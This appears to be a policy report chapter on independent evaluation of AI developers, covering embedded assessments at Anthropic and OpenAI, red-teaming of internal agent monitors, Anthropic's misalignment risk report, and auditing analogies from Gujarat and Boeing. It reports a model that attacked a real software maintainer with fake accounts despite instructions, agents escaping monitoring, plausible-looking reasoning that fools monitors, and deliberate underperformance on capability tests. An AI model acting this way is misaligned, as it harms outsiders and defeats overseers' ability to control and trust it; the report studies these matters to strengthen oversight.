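
### Embedded assessments so far

All the embedded assessments of AI developers' internal systems date from 2026, and most have been small.

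| Assessment | People and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Systems for monitoring internal agents | Covered only some of those systems |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Two people, three weeks | Code, monitor settings, internal documents, about a dozen staff | Covered the system only as it stood on 21 July |
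| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August (Hugging Face incident) | Six days on site | Records of the agents' behaviour | Evaluators couldn't query the model or see infrastructure data directly |
| METR at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October (research speed) | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data, about 15 interviews | No hands-on use of unreleased models |
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people, continuing | Internal tools and systems | Anthropic can require redactions |
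| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six people, four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, under "scoped rules of access" | The two sides dispute the scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced 13 November | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Covers only those tests |

In the March exercise, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring systems to look for weaknesses and found several new ones. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI in the summer. Rein and Kaufman (2026) say in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the work produced a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The evaluators mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring and whether an agent could disable or get around the monitor.

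Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that the two organizations found several ways an agent could, in principle, have escaped monitoring. They also estimated that the system covered roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic. OpenAI could have truthfully said that it monitored its agents while as much as a quarter of their activity went unwatched. No outsider could have produced the coverage estimate through the public interface.

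Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses METR found that affected its working safeguards. METR hasn't checked, so regulators have only the company's word for this. A short return visit to test the fixes would take little effort compared with the original exercise.

One or two evaluators found new weaknesses at each company in three weeks, which suggests that the developers' own staff had been missing things. There could easily be more weaknesses. If the evaluators had found nothing, such a brief search would have been poor evidence that the monitoring was sound.

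The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was even more constrained. The evaluators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An arrangement made before the incident would have saved time because the evaluators would already have known the company's systems.

Anthropic's newer arrangement is much broader. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR's team has company equipment, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. It can require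 METR to remove certain sensitive material.

Access helps only if evaluators know how to use it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Apollo's complaint about OpenAI

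Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

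In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from what Altman promised. The company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which developers agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The programme may well fulfil the accord, because the accord committed developers to less than Altman had promised.

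Apollo planned to examine whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. It would ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

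Some disagreement was likely from the start. Apollo had called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and accepted limits on access, so it can't have expected to see everything. But if Meinke's description is right, the limits rule out much of the published plan. Studying one part of one model's training can't show whether models misbehave during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale, quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), said the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

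A regulator could probably settle the dispute by reading the agreement and a list of what Apollo requested and received. The public doesn't have either side's full evidence, but it knows about the dispute. Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, it might have had to publish a reassuring report about a small part of OpenAI's work and let readers assume it had looked at the rest.

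### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows that evaluators can learn a lot from inside a company but may be able to share little of it. METR examined how much AI had sped up the development of better AI. If each model helps to build the next, a dangerous capability could arrive before regulators or the company's own safety staff are ready for it.

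METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, and figures on computing power, staffing and AI use. It did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

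That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. Possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster.

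METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

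Inside access also showed that Anthropic's public wording was less precise than its private estimate. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its work a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and nobody outside the company could have found out otherwise.

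### What to believe when the evidence is redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

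These redactions do less damage than a refusal to share the evidence would have. METR had already seen the material when it reached its conclusions, so removing it from the report couldn't bias those conclusions. It only stopped readers from checking METR's reasoning. When a company refuses an evaluator's request for evidence, the evaluator may unknowingly reach the wrong conclusion. A regulator reading any embedded assessment should therefore ask for the list of refused requests before considering the redactions.

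Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress sped up, because METR's estimate stayed above 1 under every alternative it reported, though the lowest was only 1.1. They can be less sure that the pace doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders have to take those scores on trust.

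The 80 percent figure deserves the least weight, since METR called it a guess and readers can't see some of the evidence behind it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That finding may matter more to a regulator than the current speed, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see METR's reasons.

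For these points, readers have to decide how likely METR was to report a large acceleration if the evidence didn't support one. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz says the team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which makes the result more believable. AP (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Still, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

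A regulator can seek more than the public version of the report. McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing them, and perhaps a good safety argument too, but a weak reason to withhold them from officials bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. The EU's AI Office could use its legal powers to request the underlying data.

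In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Terms to agree before the evaluators arrive

Charnock and colleagues list seven choices to make when designing an embedded assessment: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and where they report serious concerns.

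They think evaluators should at least examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what stops those agents from doing harm, and whether the models are aligned throughout their development and use. Evaluators would have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. A rule like that would have been useful in Apollo's case, because others could have judged the reason for each refusal.

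The timing of assessments can range from visits when the developer chooses to unannounced inspections. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Continuous access lets evaluators test whether a fix has worked, which METR had not done at OpenAI, and makes it harder for a company to tidy up before a visit. If continuous assessment isn't yet practical, they would accept periodic reviews that can run longer when evaluators find something unexpected.

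The two sides would agree in advance on access, security, legal protection and the evaluators' independence. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and say whether any redactions affected its conclusions. The company would have only a narrow right to redact and couldn't remove a finding for being embarrassing.

A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. If that person didn't resolve a serious concern, the evaluators would take it to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, Charnock and colleagues would also let evaluators go to a government body with particularly serious concerns that the company has failed to deal with. For a regulator, this last step seems too important to leave until later. An evaluator who finds something alarming, but whose contract doesn't allow them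 to report it to the authorities, may be in much the same position as the Boeing employees who knew about the ten-second simulator result.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about letting outsiders in. Evaluators on site may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, such as a new training method on an employee's screen, and they may later work for a competitor.

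Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies vet evaluators, supervise them, seat them away from unrelated projects and limit what they can take off the premises. Contracts could also require a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing especially sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

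Attackers target outside evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

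These incidents are a stronger reason to avoid sending secrets to evaluators than to avoid embedding evaluators in the company. If evaluators work on the developer's own machines, the secrets can stay on site and the company can log everything the evaluators open. Charnock and colleagues count this as one of the main advantages of embedded assessment over remote testing. But the evaluators then depend on equipment the company controls, so they need a private way to talk to each other and keep notes.

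Companies may also worry that evaluators will uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Clear procedures for publication and for responding to court orders can reduce that risk but not remove it, and a regulator shouldn't want it removed. If a company would refuse an inspection for fear of what it might reveal, the regulator has more reason to insist on one.

### When the answer is no

Britain's AI Security Institute has usually tested leading models before their release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without giving the institute access. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

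The companies may not have made this decision on their own. Kelly cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both to delay the institute's access to the models until American officials had finished testing them. A senior US official told *Politico* that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had confirmed the request to Kelly by 25 September.

If the White House did make that request, the institute could infer almost nothing about whether the new models were dangerous from the companies' silence. It should have kept its existing estimate of the risk and treated the models as untested. When a model is already on sale, even a short delay means the public is using it before the institute has had a chance to examine it.

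The institute had no legal power to require access to the models. The EU's AI Office could have demanded access to them under the AI Act, whatever the White House preferred, but it would have had to find the staff to examine them.

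## Have a qualified opponent attack the safety argument

As Toronto's beach tool showed, a developer's facts can be true and still not support its conclusion. Someone therefore has to check whether the conclusion follows from the facts, and a person assigned to refute the argument will usually look harder than one assigned to approve it.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives a qualified opponent something definite to attack: claims, evidence, inferences from the evidence to the claims, and unproven assumptions on which the inferences depend. Boeing, for example, claimed that an MCAS misfire would not bring the plane down. Its evidence was FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. Boeing inferred that pilots would handle a misfire just as fast, which assumed that the two emergencies look alike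 from the cockpit.

An opponent can attack a claim with a counterexample, such as the test pilot in Boeing's own files who took more than ten seconds to respond. An opponent can also attack an assumption that fails under a condition nobody tested, such as the burst of other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. A third target is the inference from one case to another. Even if the guidance was right about a runaway stabiliser, it could still be wrong about MCAS.

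The opponent can also ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Months of uneventful passenger flights would have looked the same whether or not pilots could handle a misfire, because the sensors were working. This attack, which questions the likelihood ratio, often takes the least work because it needs no new data.

### Anthropic's case on misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the fullest safety arguments any AI developer has made public. Its 186 pages cover the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. One part deals with misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The fear is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety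 research.

Anthropic had rehearsed this kind of report a year earlier. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk from that summer's models at very low but not fully negligible. The August report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. It rests on eight claims:

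| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat the oversight that would catch them misbehaving |
| 2 | Known misalignment can be expected to do little harm |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that nobody has noticed, can be expected to do little harm |
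| 5 | The company would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in Claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | It is "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in Claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the threats that matter |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

Anthropic adds up the risk from each kind of misalignment, which is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. For the kinds Anthropic has already seen in its models, the argument depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For unnoticed, general misalignment, the argument depends mostly on Claim 3, because Anthropic is much less sure that it could contain the result.

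Claim 1 supports most of the terms in this sum, though it isn't one of them. Anthropic backs Claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Most of this evidence is that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model couldn't have hidden its misalignment.

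Some invented numbers show why an opponent should start there. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is false. If it is true, let the chance of severe hidden misalignment be 1 percent and the chance that safeguards miss it 10 percent. If it is false, let those chances be 10 and 90 percent. On average, then, the chance of misalignment is 1.9 percent and the chance of missing it is 18 percent, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.34 percent. But the correct calculation is

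0.9 × (0.01 × 0.10) + 0.1 × (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.0099

or about 1 percent, nearly three times as high. The two failures tend to occur together, because a model that can fool the tests can probably fool the safeguards too. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 is wrong.

Anthropic itself raised some of the objections an opponent would raise. It acknowledges as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also disclosed several lapses, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One was that it had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so clean reasoning becomes weaker evidence for Claim 1.

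The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review could turn up a real mistake, but a favourable verdict should carry almost no weight, since a misaligned model would have a strong incentive to give one.

### METR accepts the rating but not the argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the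 public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agrees that risk is low, but a regulator that read only that conclusion would draw the wrong lesson. If Anthropic's methods might well have produced a rating of "low" even when the risk was higher, the likelihood ratio of that rating is not far above 1, so the rating is weak evidence. METR also did not add a second reason to Anthropic's, which would normally have strengthened the conclusion. Limited ability was already part of Anthropic's support for Claim 4, and METR kept that part while putting much less weight on the rest.

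The remaining reason, that the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, also stops applying sooner. Good training and containment might keep a model's successor safe too, but one model's limited capability is no assurance about the next. Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 by the time METR's review appeared. A regulator could therefore accept the conclusion for the models of 15 July but would need a new argument for anything more capable. It also shouldn't relax any other requirement on the basis of Anthropic's safeguards, which hadn't passed review.

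An opponent should also attack METR's reason. Developers measure capability with tests, and a model could deliberately do badly on them. This is probably not a large worry for general skill, because it would be hard for a model to hide its ability across all the work that its developer trains it to do well. It is a bigger worry for a narrow skill such as evading a monitor.

### An early-warning threshold

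In November, METR reviewed the same document's section on automated research. It accepted the low risk rating but suspected that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

Anthropic sets the threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI assistance, and the dispute is partly about what counts as crossing it. Anthropic's private estimate was just below twice the earlier pace, so it was right if crossing means that the central estimate exceeds that level, but METR was right if crossing means that nobody can confidently say the pace is below it.

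The stricter reading seems better for an early warning, because missing the warning would take away the time everyone was supposed to have to prepare, which is worse than having to take a closer look after a false alarm. The developer and the regulator should agree on the reading when they set the threshold, and choose a measure that will still work near it. According to ai.rud.is, models had scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to tell them apart.

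### Two accounts of the July incident

A regulator seldom gets two investigations of the same event by parties with opposite interests, but one incident in 2026 produced them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models by running a hacking challenge in a simulated network 122 times, and in ten runs an agent targeted real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who was not involved in the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the attempt failed and that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

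Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test and the institute in blaming the model, but each made an admission against its own interest. Both published their accounts on 23 October. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had said in August that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

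In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's investigators (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They recreated the situation in a simulator and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clues that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four clues, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that attacking was harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clues. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

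An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task, but say they can't be sure without more details of the training. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5's reasoning after separate incidents in its own tests.

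Anthropic looked at all nine runs in which Mythos 5 had overstepped, while the institute concentrated on the worst one and then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of the simulated runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two sides disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew someone was testing them. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the later Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to credit training with the improvement. They are right, because their data would look much the same under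 either explanation. Anthropic has the training records and the logs of ordinary use, so a regulator should ask it for evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

An opponent could also attack weak points in the institute's work. Most models' actions seemed to contradict their answers about whether a real person would be harmed, but only three models showed a clear contradiction when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. The investigators also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the answers. That is an odd choice because Anthropic is one of the parties, although the results were unfavorable to it.

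Outside experts also disagreed about the test itself. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saying "You just don't test without monitoring", while Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

These findings bear on the Risk Report, which Anthropic published before it had reviewed the institute's transcripts. Claim 5 relies partly on the idea that a misaligned model would probably misbehave several times and the company would catch it at least once. If a monitor has an independent 50 percent chance of catching each attempt, it will catch at least one of five 97 percent of the time. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made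 its actions look justified. If half of misaligned models have an excuse that the monitor always accepts, and they use it every time, the chance of catching a misaligned model cannot exceed 50 percent, however many attempts it makes.

### Rules for a fair contest

An opponent needs to see the evidence the developer relied on, including whatever was left out of the public version. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for the 2025 pilot, so METR could judge whether the redactions changed what a reader would conclude. The October 2026 reviewers had only the internal report, so they could find gaps in its reasoning but couldn't search the logs for a counterexample. The developer should also see the opponent's tests, because it can't correct mistakes in tests it hasn't seen. After the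 July incident, a few researchers at both the institute and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group used redacted ones.

The developer should then answer each objection in writing, by accepting it, rebutting it with evidence, or admitting that it doesn't know. An exchange over Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, comes close to this. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. If METR had published only the updated review, readers could not have told which criticisms led to changes.

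A written answer also commits the developer to an explanation that others can test. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic described its hacking incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, a view it later retreated from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A qualified opponent might have caught the problem before the letter went out.

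Reviewers who disagree with one another should say so on the record. The FDA's advisers on varenicline split three ways, and the agency learned much more from that than it would have from "a majority favoured removing the warning". Dissenters should also name the result that would have changed their minds, since that often suggests the next test to run.

Neither the developer nor the opponent should be the judge. The opponent has been asked to find fault and can't be expected to weigh the safety argument fairly. The regulator can usually decide, but it is badly placed to do so when its own rule or conduct is in dispute, as NHTSA's was over air bags. UK AISI had the same difficulty after July and is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic has also hired METR, for an initial eight weeks, to investigate the separate incidents in its own tests, and has permitted its staff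 to share confidential information. METR is a sensible choice for both jobs, but it has acted as Anthropic's opponent several times, and a regulator would want someone else to judge a dispute between the two.

### Can an opponent always find a doubt?

Developers can reasonably object that this process has no natural end. Anyone can suggest that a model may be hiding something, and no number of tests will completely refute it. In the weedkiller example, two verified studies raised the probability of safety to 94 percent, above the 90 percent needed for approval. If an opponent persuades the regulator that there is even a one-in-300 chance that both studies share a flaw that guarantees a good result, the probability falls to 90 percent and the approval is in doubt. With a one-in-100 chance, it falls to 83 percent. Almost any clever person could make a one-in-100 flaw sound plausible, and the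 delay would hurt the patients or farmers who need the product.

The opponent should therefore have to say how likely the flaw is and why, and what evidence would remove the doubt. The judge can set aside an objection that wouldn't change the decision even if it were correct, or one that applies equally to every product already on sale. It also helps to know how often the opponent has accepted a safety case, because a rejection from someone who rejects every case is as uninformative as a success from a sponsor whose trials always succeed. METR agreed in both of its reviews that the risk was low, so its criticisms of the argument are harder to dismiss as habit.

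Quite possibly, no developer could currently rule out misalignment to METR's satisfaction. In that case the failure reflects the state of the science as much as Anthropic's work, and the regulator has to decide with the doubt unresolved by weighing the harm from each kind of error. But METR's main doubt, that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, could be tested. Outsiders could prepare twenty models, ten of them deliberately misaligned, and ask Anthropic's assessors to pick out the misaligned ones without knowing how many there were. If the assessors cleared nine of the ten sound models and only one of the misaligned ones, an all-clear would have a likelihood ratio of about 9. The ratio for a real model would probably be lower, because planted misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that arose by accident.

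## Keep the reviewers independent of the developer

Even a well-qualified reviewer who depends on the developer will find it hard to attack the developer's case. This dependence can take several forms, most of which don't require anyone to be dishonest.

If the developer chooses the reviewer, it will prefer one known for being lenient. If the developer also pays, a harsh report upsets the reviewer's customer. The hope of further work can matter more to the reviewer than the fee. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million for a review and hopes for ten more like it, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the client from 90 percent to 50 percent. The harsh report would then cost the firm $4 million in expected fees, four times what it earns from the current review.

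A developer that can approve or redact a report can also soften it after the reviewer has finished. Reviewers and developers may be former colleagues who share assumptions, so neither thinks to question them. The reviewer may also need the developer's help to do the work. Private companies largely control the data and computing power that an AI audit requires, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

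### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these pressures matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution board. The factories chose and paid the auditors, although an audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Competition had pushed the average price of an audit down to about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

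Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the pollution board on 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed how audits worked:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
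- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles from their boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers', so auditors who made up readings evidently chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

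Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by 80 percent. If auditors passed every reading that was within the limit, they also passed about 65 percent of those over it under the old system and about 14 percent under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a clean report, as evidence of compliance, therefore rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

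Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. They reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The factories then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the board, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

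Because each factory got all the changes together, nobody can be sure which one improved the audits. Reported pollution jumped when the scheme began paying auditors for accuracy, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and with back-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

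### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

American aviation regulators went further than Gujarat's and, for practical reasons, let the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. A manufacturer's engineers also know a new design better than a visiting official can.

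The FAA used to pick individual engineers at a company, who dealt with the agency directly. By the end of 2009, large manufacturers had switched to running their own units of authorised employees. The company selected the unit's members, and the FAA supervised the unit as a whole. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

Members of the unit acted for the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey that House investigators later obtained, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. This may partly explain why, as far as the investigators could tell, none of the members who knew about the slow response to an MCAS misfire in the simulator told the FAA.

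Even if the FAA could have afforded to do all the work itself, that wouldn't have fully solved the problem. The same investigators heard from FAA specialists whose managers had overruled them on safety questions at Boeing's urging. The specialists worked for the government, but their managers had dealt with Boeing for years and relied on its expertise.

The 2020 aviation act kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over who joins a unit, and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with members' work for the agency. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced the opportunities for retaliation. The panel still thought managers could punish a member through salary or the order of layoffs.

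In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to fly, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's back-checks. If the FAA kept finding problems in its weeks that Boeing's staff did not find in theirs, it would have reason to examine how Boeing's staff were checking the aircraft.

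### An institute with two opposed sponsors

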